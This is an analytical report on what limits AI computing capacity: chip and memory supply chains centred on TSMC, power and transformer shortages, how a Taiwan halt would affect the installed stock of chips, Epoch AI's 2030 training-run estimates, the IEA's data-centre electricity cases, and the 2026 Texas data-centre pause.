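# Power limits, chip shortages and a Taiwan conflict as turning points for AI computing capacity

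## How AI computing capacity is built and how supply can be cut

Computing capacity, or compute, is the processing power used to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic in AI models and sold in one package with their memory. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. A developer may need hundreds of thousands of these chips to train a leading model, and more to run it for customers.

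Compute therefore depends on a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, on memory from three companies, and on enough electricity to run the finished chips. An interruption at any of these points could slow AI development everywhere, or in one country but not another. The size of the effect would depend on how long each part takes to replace and how many chips people already have.

### From design to grid connection

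An AI chip starts as a set of design files. By late 2025 Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. The other large designers are Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Design depends more on skilled people than on factories. A cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer to design, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, which notes that Google introduced the second generation of its own AI chip, the TPU, 27 months after the first. Engineers tailor each design to one manufacturing process, using technical rules from the plant's owner, so a designer who loses one manufacturer cannot simply send the same files to another.

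The manufacturer then builds the design up in layers, over hundreds of steps, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. These are called logic wafers because they carry the chip's logic, the parts that do the arithmetic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures nearly every AI chip. AI chips need leading-edge fabrication, meaning the 5-nanometre class of processes and smaller ones, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 5 and 3 nanometres. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan. It relies on a single supplier, ASML of the Netherlands, for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Among the large designers, only Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain, which it has done since US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

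A new chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on a 2026 earnings call, as quoted by SemiWiki, a site that covers the semiconductor industry. A plant that TSMC orders today would therefore reach full output in three to five years, and any plant due to reach it sooner is already on the schedule. TSMC has scheduled its next 3-nanometre plants for Tainan in southern Taiwan in the first half of 2027, Arizona in the second half of 2027 and Japan in 2028, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

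AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that it doesn't have to wait for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins memory and processor on one silicon base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), dominates the market. So even a chip with Korean memory and an American design depends on TSMC both to make its processor and to package it.

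There is no rule of thumb as plain as Wei's for packaging lines and memory plants, but the length of the shortage gives a rough idea of how long expansion takes. Epoch AI names logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production and judges that all three have been in tight supply since 2023, so more than two years of expansion did not close the gap.

Assemblers next mount the packaged chips on circuit boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. Epoch AI does not count this work among the principal bottlenecks. The racks go to a data centre, which usually belongs to a large cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, run almost entirely on machines owned by partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's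 *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip is first used half a quarter to two quarters after it is sold.

Getting power to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and the servers, cooling and other equipment around it roughly double that, so a million chips need about two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. A site receiving that much power needs large transformers to convert the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level local equipment can use. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports waits of three to five years for the biggest units, up from 24 to 30 months before the boom. A new power plant also needs its own transformer to feed the grid, and ColoradoBiz, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that the wait for that type had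 passed 160 weeks by early 2026. Gas turbines are even scarcer, and GE Vernova, a major manufacturer, had a backlog of 100 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026, with deliveries years away.

Besides equipment, computing capacity needs power delivered to a particular place. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that the immediate risk is a lack of electricity where and when it is needed, not a global shortage. A country can generate enough electricity while one region lacks the lines to deliver it, and high-voltage lines can take longer to arrange than power plants. He gives the example of West London, where a cluster of data centres contributed to so much grid congestion that, from 2022, some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

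A company can finish a data centre in under two years, but a large transformer ordered on the first day of construction may not arrive for three to five years. Anyone who builds that fast must have reserved the equipment early, found a site that already had a grid connection, or brought in generators.

### Installed stock and flow

AI chips vary widely in computing power, so the number of chips is a poor measure of capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert a chip, Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' stated specifications, and actual performance can differ.

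An actor's installed stock is all the AI chips it already has and can power. Its flow is the number of new chips it receives per month or year. A factory closure stops the flow but does not reduce the stock, so the damage depends on how large the flow is relative to the stock.

A short identity gives the answer. Suppose that the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and that nobody retires any chips. If the stock today is *S*, a year ago it was *S/g*, and everything in between arrived during the year. The share of the stock that is less than a year old is therefore

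(*S* − *S/g*) / *S* = 1 − 1/*g*.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, about 62% of the world's AI compute would be less than a year old.

That result needs checking because "compute capacity" could mean either the total stock or the newly added chips, and the identity requires the growth of the stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* gives clearer figures for 2025, when the global stock triples and additions are 2.7 times those of 2024. Tripling means that 67% of the year-end stock was added during the year. If additions then grew 2.6-fold in the following year, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold and the share added that year would be 63%. The two readings give similar results because the stock and additions grow at the same rate under steady growth. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions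 have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and that the evidence for any further slowdown is not statistically significant.

Retirements have little effect on the share of capacity that is less than a year old. If owners scrapped 5% of the old stock during the year, that share would rise by one or two percentage points, and Epoch AI also expects the effect to be small. The unit used to measure capacity may matter more. According to the same November 2026 insight, "agentic inference capacity", roughly the capacity to run AI systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in the year. If all of that growth came from new hardware, 78% of this capacity would be less than a year old. The share would be lower if software also sped up old chips.

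The same identity also gives the shortfall from a future supply cut. An actor that expected its stock to grow by a factor of *g* = 2.6 in the coming year but receives no new chips ends the year with 1/2.6 of the planned stock, a shortfall of 62%. If it loses only a fraction *c* of the year's expected chips, the shortfall is *c* × (1 − 1/*g*), so a cut of one-fifth leaves it about 12% short. The same interruption causes a larger shortfall relative to the plan when compute has been growing faster.

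### Ceiling, shortage and halt

Each AI chip needs a logic die, memory, packaging and a powered place to run, so the scarcest of these limits the amount of usable new compute. Extra wafers add nothing when memory is short, and extra chips sit in warehouses when there is no electricity to run them. But power shortages, memory shortages and the loss of Taiwan's plants each cut supply in a different way.

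Power limits slow the rate at which new chips can go into service without reducing the existing stock, so they lower *g* for as long as the grid lags behind. Planners can usually see these limits coming, because the queues for transformers and grid connections are years long. They can respond by moving to another region or supplying their own electricity. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches the power they ask to draw from the grid. The loss of capacity grows the longer the limits last. If growth slowed from 2.6 to 2 times a year, the stock would be 23% below its old path after one year and more than half below it after three. That is close to the effect of a full year without any new chips, though no single event would mark it.

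When memory and packaging are in short supply, price and contracts decide who gets them. The four largest AI chip designers already use the large majority of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging, and in 2025 their demand pushed up the price of memory for phones, cars and game consoles. Because total output keeps rising during a shortage, the shortage may affect who holds the world's computing capacity more than how much of it there is. Buyers who reserved supply early gain on the others. The shortage eases when new production lines open, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to open them.

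A fabrication halt is a period in which Taiwan's leading-edge plants make or export no chips. Higher prices could not quickly replace the lost supply, because a new plant takes three to five years to build and ramp up. TSMC does most of its packaging in Taiwan, as well as most of its wafer production, so wafers finished elsewhere might have nowhere to be packaged. Chips already sold would keep coming into service for a few months. After that, the stock would grow only by what plants outside Taiwan could add, and each owner's relative position would depend mostly on how many chips it held when the halt began. Huawei's separate supply chain would keep running, but it made only about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

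A component can move from one category to another. An accident that destroyed a large memory plant would turn a shortage into something closer to a halt, and a naval blockade that let some cargo through would be more like a severe shortage than a halt.

### Branch points and the causes of shocks

Writers of AI scenarios often organise them around branch points, which are events or limits after which the future splits into clearly different courses. A year-long halt in Taiwan would be one, because rivals could no longer easily overtake one another by buying more chips and would mostly have to make do with what they own. A one-month halt probably would not be. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a month's additions are about 8% of the stock, and losing them would be a nuisance to a developer but unlikely to change who leads. A modest loss could still matter, however, if it fell on one of two closely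 matched rivals and spared the other.

Shocks also differ in their cause. An exogenous shock has causes outside AI, such as an earthquake severe enough to stop TSMC's plants. An endogenous shock is a response to AI progress, such as the US export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced AI chips because of what the chips make possible.

Shocks unrelated to AI and shocks provoked by AI progress are likely to come at different times. The chance of an earthquake is much the same each year whatever AI systems can do, so the chance of at least one grows with the number of years that pass, and faster AI development leaves less time for one to strike before the decisive stage. A shock that AI progress provokes becomes more likely as the systems improve, and would tend to come when losing compute matters most. Memory shortages are mainly of the second kind, since AI demand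 creates them and they would ease on their own if interest in AI faded.

A conflict over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI. China's claim to the island is far older than AI, and an election or a collision at sea could set off a crisis. But AI could also affect the timing. If the Chinese government believed the United States was about to gain a lasting lead through chips made in Taiwan, it might see a reason to act sooner, or to wait if it hoped to obtain those chips itself. A scenario that puts a blockade in a particular year has to choose between these causes, and that choice strongly affects the date.

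## Epoch AI's estimate of the largest training run possible by 2030

The effect of a supply shock depends on how much computing capacity would have grown without it. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, estimates that growth by the size of the largest possible training run, the long computation in which a developer builds a model from data. Runs are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2e21 FLOP (a 2 followed by 21 zeros) in 2019, and its GPT-4 took about 2e25 in 2023. Epoch AI concluded that a developer could probably carry out a run of about 2e29 FLOP by 2030, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's. Electricity supply would be the first limit on a larger run, and chip supply the second.

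### Four ceilings, of which the lowest binds

Epoch AI first reached the 2e29 FLOP figure by extrapolation. The largest training runs of mid-2024 took about 5e25 FLOP, and training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so six more years at that rate lead to 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI then checked whether the physical inputs could support such a run. For electricity, chips, training data and communication speed, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could obtain, and the largest run that share would allow. A run needs all four inputs, so the lowest of these four estimates is the largest run possible.

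Because the 2030 values of these inputs are unknown, the researchers gave each one a probability distribution that matched their low, middle and high guesses. They also assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data-centre power and growth in chip production, reasoning that large investments in one will bring investments in the other. This raises the estimate somewhat, because plentiful chips coincide with scarce power less often.

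The ranges below are Epoch AI's 80% intervals.

| Input | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6e28 to 2e32 |
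| Latency | the delay as chips pass results to one another | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The estimate for data has the widest range because it is unclear how well images, video and machine-written text can replace human writing. Latency would stop only runs at least ten times larger than the trend implies.

### From 27 megawatts to 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI started its power estimate from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8e25 FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100s. It allowed about 1,700 watts per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, or 27 MW for the cluster. A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. At the same efficiency, it would need 135 GW, more than a quarter of the average output of all US power plants in 2023.

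Epoch AI expected three changes to shrink that figure. The energy efficiency of training chips improved about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, and six more years of this give a factor of roughly 4. Developers were also moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which lets an H100 do twice as many operations per second for the same power. And runs had been getting 20% longer each year. Over six years that triples their length, and spreading the same work over three times as many days cuts the power to a third. So the estimate is

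27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW,

which the study rounds to 6 GW.

The factor of 3 for longer runs is the weakest of these. Llama 3.1 trained for 72 days, so a run three times as long would take seven months, and the developer would be stuck with its methods while rivals who started later could use better ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, recent reports suggested that frontier training runs had settled at around two months by 2025. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, that growth could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips to compensate. If runs stay at 72 days, the calculation above gives 17 GW.

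One developer probably could not get even 5.6 GW at a single site. Epoch AI estimated that the largest campuses of 2030 would have 1 to 5 GW. Northern Virginia, the biggest data-centre hub in the United States, had connections for about 5 GW across nearly 300 data centres. But a developer can spread one run over several sites, each processing part of the data and exchanging updates with the others, and Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre. The distance between sites is not much of an obstacle. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round an 11,000 km fibre loop joining the main US hubs, and Epoch AI calculated that a run with delays of this size could still reach 6e31 FLOP.

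US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, which would reach 90 GW in 2030 at 15% growth a year. Uses other than AI, growing at 8% a year, would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-placed company might hold a third of that and devote four-fifths of its share to one run, giving such a network about 8 GW. That is enough to supply the 5.6 GW needed, but the margin is sensitive to the growth rate. The company would have about 3 GW for the run with 10% growth and about 15 GW with 20%.

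Epoch AI cautiously limited power supply to what utilities and analysts forecast. Cost alone would not prevent a larger supply. Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that a developer who planned three to five years ahead could add gas or solar plants. The harder obstacles are transmission lines, which take about ten years to build, queues for grid connections, and transformers. The study put the wait for transformers at up to two years, and it has grown since.

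Epoch AI's estimate of the power limit covers only the United States. The institute noted that Chinese providers had installed over a terawatt of generating capacity in the previous decade. A power limit that holds back American developers in 2030 would not necessarily hold back Chinese ones, for whom chips are the harder problem.

### The chip ceiling

An H100 can perform 2e15 8-bit operations a second in theory and about 40% of that in practice. A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP therefore needs about 16 million H100-equivalents.

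In 2024 packaging and memory limited how many AI chips the industry could make. TSMC was raising its CoWoS packaging output from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to a projected 33,000 to 35,000 a year later, and it planned to increase output by 60% a year through 2026. Forecasts for growth in high-bandwidth memory ranged from 45% to 60% a year. From these figures Epoch AI projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and that the speed of new chips would rise by 44% a year. Logic wafers looked ample, since the 2 million H100s that analysts expected for 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. Epoch AI assumed that data-centre chips would get a fifth of the 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers it projected through 2030, and at that share wafer supply barely affects the result.

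One developer can't buy all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that Google, the largest holder, had about a third of them at the start of 2024. It assumed that a developer would use four-fifths of its chips for training, because when training compute quadruples every year, serving last year's models takes only a small part of the new total. Under these assumptions, one run could use about 26% of the world's AI chips. The middle estimate is then 100 million H100-equivalents and a run of 9e29 FLOP, four and a half times what the trend requires. If TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below for AI chips, the ceiling would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

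Two of these assumptions now look wrong. Epoch AI now names logic wafers among the three main bottlenecks, and OpenAI, for example, holds far less than a third of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and customers together, and that the five best-equipped developers combined probably used less than half. If the largest developer holds an eighth of the chips instead of a third, the chip ceiling falls from 9e29 to about 3.4e29 FLOP, which is still above the trend, but the developer's power falls from 8 GW to 3 GW, which is too little to keep up with the trend.

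That may be too pessimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so their shares are rising. The 30 GW for AI also looks low, because Epoch AI judged a year later that more than 50 GW in the United States was plausible by 2030. A developer with an eighth of 50 GW that put four-fifths of it into one run would have 5 GW for that run, which is nearly enough.

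### The estimates of 2025

In an April 2025 paper for Epoch AI, Pilz and colleagues projected the growth of AI supercomputers, the clusters on which developers train their models. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that, if trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million AI chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, more than any existing industrial facility. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably meet the first two requirements but were less sure about the power. The 2024 study expected chips to become about eight times faster by 2030, so 2 million of them would roughly match the 16 million H100-equivalents.

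The range of 4 to 16 GW comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry. In Epoch AI's summary, training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, leading chips become 40% more efficient a year, and training runs lengthen by 10% to 20% a year, less than half the earlier pace. Dividing the middle values, 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), gives power growth of about 2.8 times a year. The white paper's range is 2.2 to 2.9, and 2.2 is also the historical rate. Over five years, the difference between 2.2 and 2.9 compounds to a factor of four, matching the fourfold range from 4 to 16 GW. The 4 and 16 GW figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the forecast.

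These figures are for demand. The researchers did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and they warned that the upper end in particular might not be feasible. The 2024 estimate of 5.6 GW falls in the lower part of the range mainly because it assumes much longer training runs.

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs of 2030 at about 1e29 FLOP and 10 GW. That is half the compute of the 2024 estimate and nearly twice the power. The 10 GW figure extrapolates past growth in training power, 2.1-fold a year, so it need not match the compute figure exactly. Without the longer runs assumed in the 2024 estimate, the same arithmetic gives a similar figure of about 8.4 GW for 1e29 FLOP in 72 days. The report lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a departure from trend, and acknowledges that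 runs beyond a few gigawatts may prove logistically impossible by 2030.

Another of its figures points to a limit that has little to do with electricity. In 2025 one frontier run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it lasted. Training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year and installed compute 2.3 times, so this share roughly doubles each year if runs don't get longer. It would pass the 26% share in the 2024 study around the start of 2029, or around the end of 2029 if installed compute grows 2.6 times a year, the more recent figure. A developer already using a quarter of the world's chips for one run could hardly keep increasing its training compute four- or fivefold a year.

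The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, cites the 2024 study for the claim that compute per model could keep growing at current rates "without hitting fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production". Epoch AI's own estimate leaves no slack, because its combined ceiling and the trend both stand at 2e29 in 2030. The report also includes OECD scenarios, which cite the same study to support both a future in which shortages of hardware and energy slow AI progress and one in which progress continues. The study can support either because its 80% interval spans a factor of 100. Bengio and colleagues list whether energy and chip production can keep up as a gap in the evidence.

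### Training runs and data centres by late 2026

Growth since 2024 has so far kept up with the assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The largest known run, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5e26 FLOP, ten times the record of mid-2024. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 400 times larger. If there has been no larger run since Grok 4, reaching that size by the end of 2030 would take 4.5-fold growth in each of the four years, and reaching the 1e29 FLOP in *AI in 2030* would take 3.8-fold growth. An undisclosed larger run would lower both rates.

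The largest AI data centres are approaching 1 GW, according to Epoch AI in November 2026. That was the bottom of the range estimated in 2024 for a single campus in 2030, so construction is ahead of schedule. A site would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year to reach 5.6 GW by the end of 2030, and twofold a year to reach 16 GW. A gigawatt campus would not necessarily devote all its power to one training run, because the same site can also run experiments and serve users. In 2025, training, experiments and serving users each accounted for about a third of AI power demand.

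Training costs are now rising 3.5-fold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold a year Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study. In that study, Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a 2e29 FLOP run would cost about $200 billion and left open whether anyone would pay that much.

### What the ceiling leaves out

Every growth rate in the 2024 model is positive. Chip production grows by 30% to 100% a year, leading-edge wafer output by 5% to 20%, and data-centre power by roughly 10% to 30%. The 80% intervals describe uncertainty about how fast supply expands, and none of the model's inputs represents the loss of a supplier. *AI in 2030* mentions war only in passing, among outside events that could disrupt investment. Epoch AI chose 2030 as a horizon, not as the predicted date of any event, and the same model can run for earlier or later years.

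The estimates therefore assume no disruptions. Removing that assumption would require an annual probability for each kind of disruption and an estimate of how much computing capacity would remain afterwards. Even an illustrative probability of 3% a year gives about an 11% chance of at least one disruption in four years.

The damage would depend on how far the chip ceiling is above the trend. If deliveries of new chips stopped for all of 2030, when the stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold, the middle estimate of the ceiling would drop from 9e29 to about 3.5e29 FLOP. The 2e29 FLOP run implied by the trend would still be possible. For a developer with an eighth of the world's chips, the ceiling would drop from 3.4e29 to 1.3e29 FLOP, and the run would be delayed.

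## Electricity: the International Energy Agency's four cases and the 2026 Texas pause

The training runs in Epoch AI's estimate would compete for power with every other data centre. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, forecasts in terawatt-hours (TWh) how much electricity all data centres will use. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. In April 2025 the IEA published *Energy and AI*, which contains four cases for data-centre consumption up to 2035, and it updated them in 2026.

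### Four cases and one year of measurements

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to *Energy demand from AI*, the part of the IEA's 2025 report that describes the cases. Their consumption had grown 12% a year over the previous five years. In the Base Case, the IEA's central projection, it more than doubles by 2030 and reaches about 1,200 TWh by 2035. The other three cases change the assumptions about AI adoption, efficiency and bottlenecks.

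| Case | What the IEA changes | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing (central projection) | 945 | about 1,200 |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption; bottlenecks in chips and grids ease | about 1,250 | over 1,700 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services, with more efficient software, chips and buildings | below Base | about 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local power bottlenecks, tight supply chains | levelling off near 700 | about 700 |

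*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's update, describes the Lift-Off case as a tripling, so its 2030 figure is three times the 2024 level.

The Headwinds case does not show the effect of a power shortage alone, because it combines slow grids with weak demand for AI and the IEA does not separate the two. An estimate from the same 2025 report comes closer: about 20% of planned data-centre projects could face delays unless grid operators relieve the strain on their networks, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. If those projects held a fifth of a year's new chips and were all delayed by a year, computing capacity would end that year about 12% below plan.

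Consumption reached about 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. From there, it would have to grow 14% a year to reach the Base Case figure for 2030, or 21% a year to reach the Lift-Off figure. Growth in 2025, the only year measured since the forecast, was between those two rates. If growth stayed at 17%, consumption would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030.

Spencer and Singh kept the Base Case almost unchanged, at 950 TWh in 2030. The largest technology companies planned to increase their capital spending by about 75% in 2026, which was a reason to raise the estimate, but waits for electrical equipment had lengthened and high-bandwidth memory had run short. They judged that these bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely before 2030, so Lift-Off now stays closer to the Base Case until then. After 2030 they see room for consumption even higher than in Lift-Off. The two lower cases now depart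 from the Base Case somewhat later, because investment is strong.

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and in the IEA's Base Case it more than triples by 2030, to about 465 TWh, growing roughly 25% a year. How much computing this allows depends on efficiency. Spencer and Singh put the efficiency gains of leading AI chips at 30% to 40% a year, which would let compute grow about 1.7-fold a year, far below the recent 2.6-fold. In 2025, however, the world's installed compute tripled on Epoch AI's figures while electricity use at AI-focused sites rose only 50%, so compute per unit of electricity apparently doubled, although the IEA and Epoch AI may not be counting the same machines. If that doubling continued each year, compute could grow 2.5-fold a year in the Base Case. By 2030, the two efficiency assumptions lead to stocks of compute that differ about sevenfold.

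The IEA's model starts with industry projections of server shipments, in which yearly deliveries of AI chips grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and then calculates how much electricity those servers will use. The Base Case is therefore largely a forecast of chip deliveries. It can show how much power the expected chips need, but it accounts for the grid failing to supply that power only through the IEA's judgement.

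### Why a grid connection takes years

When a developer applies for a grid connection, the grid operator studies whether existing lines and power plants can safely serve the new load and what additions it would require. Operators must run similar studies for new power plants, so a rush of either kind of applicant slows both. If operators study projects one at a time, a single withdrawal can change the results for everyone further back in the queue.

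Construction adds further delay after the study. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to NS Energy, and the wait for transformers and cables doubled in three years. Spencer and Singh put the average wait for a transformer at two to three years, though the largest units take longer. Gas turbines can take around five years. Orders for them rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the update. A developer who orders a turbine in December 2026 may therefore not receive it until the end of 2031.

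Some of these steps can overlap, but the connection date depends on the slowest one. In many places a connection takes five to ten years, so much of the heavy equipment that will supply data centres in 2030 must already be on order.

Long waits also encourage developers to apply early and in several places, which makes the queues longer. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had about 63 GW of requests from large customers in December 2024, 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The total reached 438 GW in June (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*) and 474 GW by August, about 90% of it for data centres. For comparison, the record for peak demand across the whole ERCOT grid is 91 GW, set on 22 July 2026 (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center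 Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit every new data centre seeking a grid connection, and to let none connect until the audits were complete. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), developers had to disclose details including their tax breaks, power and water use, owners, and plans to limit noise and traffic.

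Abbott had courted the industry for a decade. In 2015 he signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centres, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". He changed course in an election year, as rural communities objected to projects near them (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The industry's own growth therefore led to the pause.

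It also led ERCOT to postpone "Batch Zero", a study meant to shorten the queue by assessing all qualifying requests of 75 megawatts (MW) or more together and dividing the available transmission capacity among them. To enter, most applicants had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July (Mondaq, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero*, 2026), which comes to $50 million for a one-gigawatt site. On 20 August, the commission allowed ERCOT to keep sorting applicants provisionally during the audit. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reported a preliminary count of 362 loads totalling 191.8 GW inside the study and 373 loads totalling more than 300 GW outside it.

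The pause had wide gaps. The order may not have reached projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's territory, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). The same applies to sites that generate all their own electricity and never join the grid. Earlier approvals also remained valid. Galaxy (2026), a data-centre developer, said that ERCOT had classed two of its projects, totalling about 1.6 GW, as already approved, so they would not have to compete for capacity in the new study.

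On 21 September Abbott closed one of these gaps by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air-pollution and construction-site permits, to issue none for data centres until ERCOT completed its review, but enforcement was patchy. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026) cites two campaign groups as saying that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centres. In October the agency suspended 17 construction permits and shut down an automated portal that was still approving applications.

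Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium of her own. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on local impacts, and by 16 November the agency was processing permits again. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* describes this as the end of the whole freeze. The Texas Tribune's account, published by La Nación as *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, covers only environmental permits. Abbott's August order made grid connections depend on completion of the audit, which ERCOT was still working on as of 3 December. By then, 95% of the projects had replied, but only six were willing to publish their answers, according to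 KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings to the commission on 17 December.

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She wants to stop new data-center approvals until the legislature, whose session runs until May, passes rules. Energy News Beat, in *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, reports that she doubts she can stop projects already approved, and that a bill backed by a majority of the state Senate would take effect in September 2027.

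Which projects a pause stops matters more than how long it lasts. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites the research firm Modo Energy, which counted about 25 GW of data centres under construction in Texas, another 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW that developers had only announced or submitted for grid studies. A moratorium on new permits would not stop the first two groups. The 25 GW under construction is about half of what Epoch AI judged plausible for AI in the United States by 2030, although not all of the Texas construction is for AI.

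The pause has probably reduced computing capacity very little so far. One of Galaxy's projects was approved in January 2026 and is expected to receive power in 2028. If that interval is typical, a project delayed by four months in 2026 would otherwise have opened in 2028 or later, so any loss will appear then.

### Whether power will limit AI in the United States

People who expect power to limit American AI can point to waits of five years or more for a grid connection, the queue in Texas and local resistance. Opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and New York has imposed a one-year ban on new data centres above 50 MW.

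The queue is weak evidence of demand, though. The data centres in the Texas queue would draw more than 400 GW, while all the world's data centres averaged about 55 GW in 2025. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the Texas utility commission, said in June that much of that load "will not actually come here", as Kern reports. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to pay most of the cost of the grid upgrades they need, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state and prove that they control a site. The delays are real, but the size of the queue is a poor guide to how many real projects they hold up.

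Epoch AI's 2024 study took the more relaxed view that developers can afford to get around a slow grid. Spencer and Singh's cost figures support this. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its computers, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant of the same capacity, so paying for a nuclear plant alongside each data centre would add only 10% to 20% to a company's bill. Gas is quicker, and even expensive power costs less than leaving chips idle.

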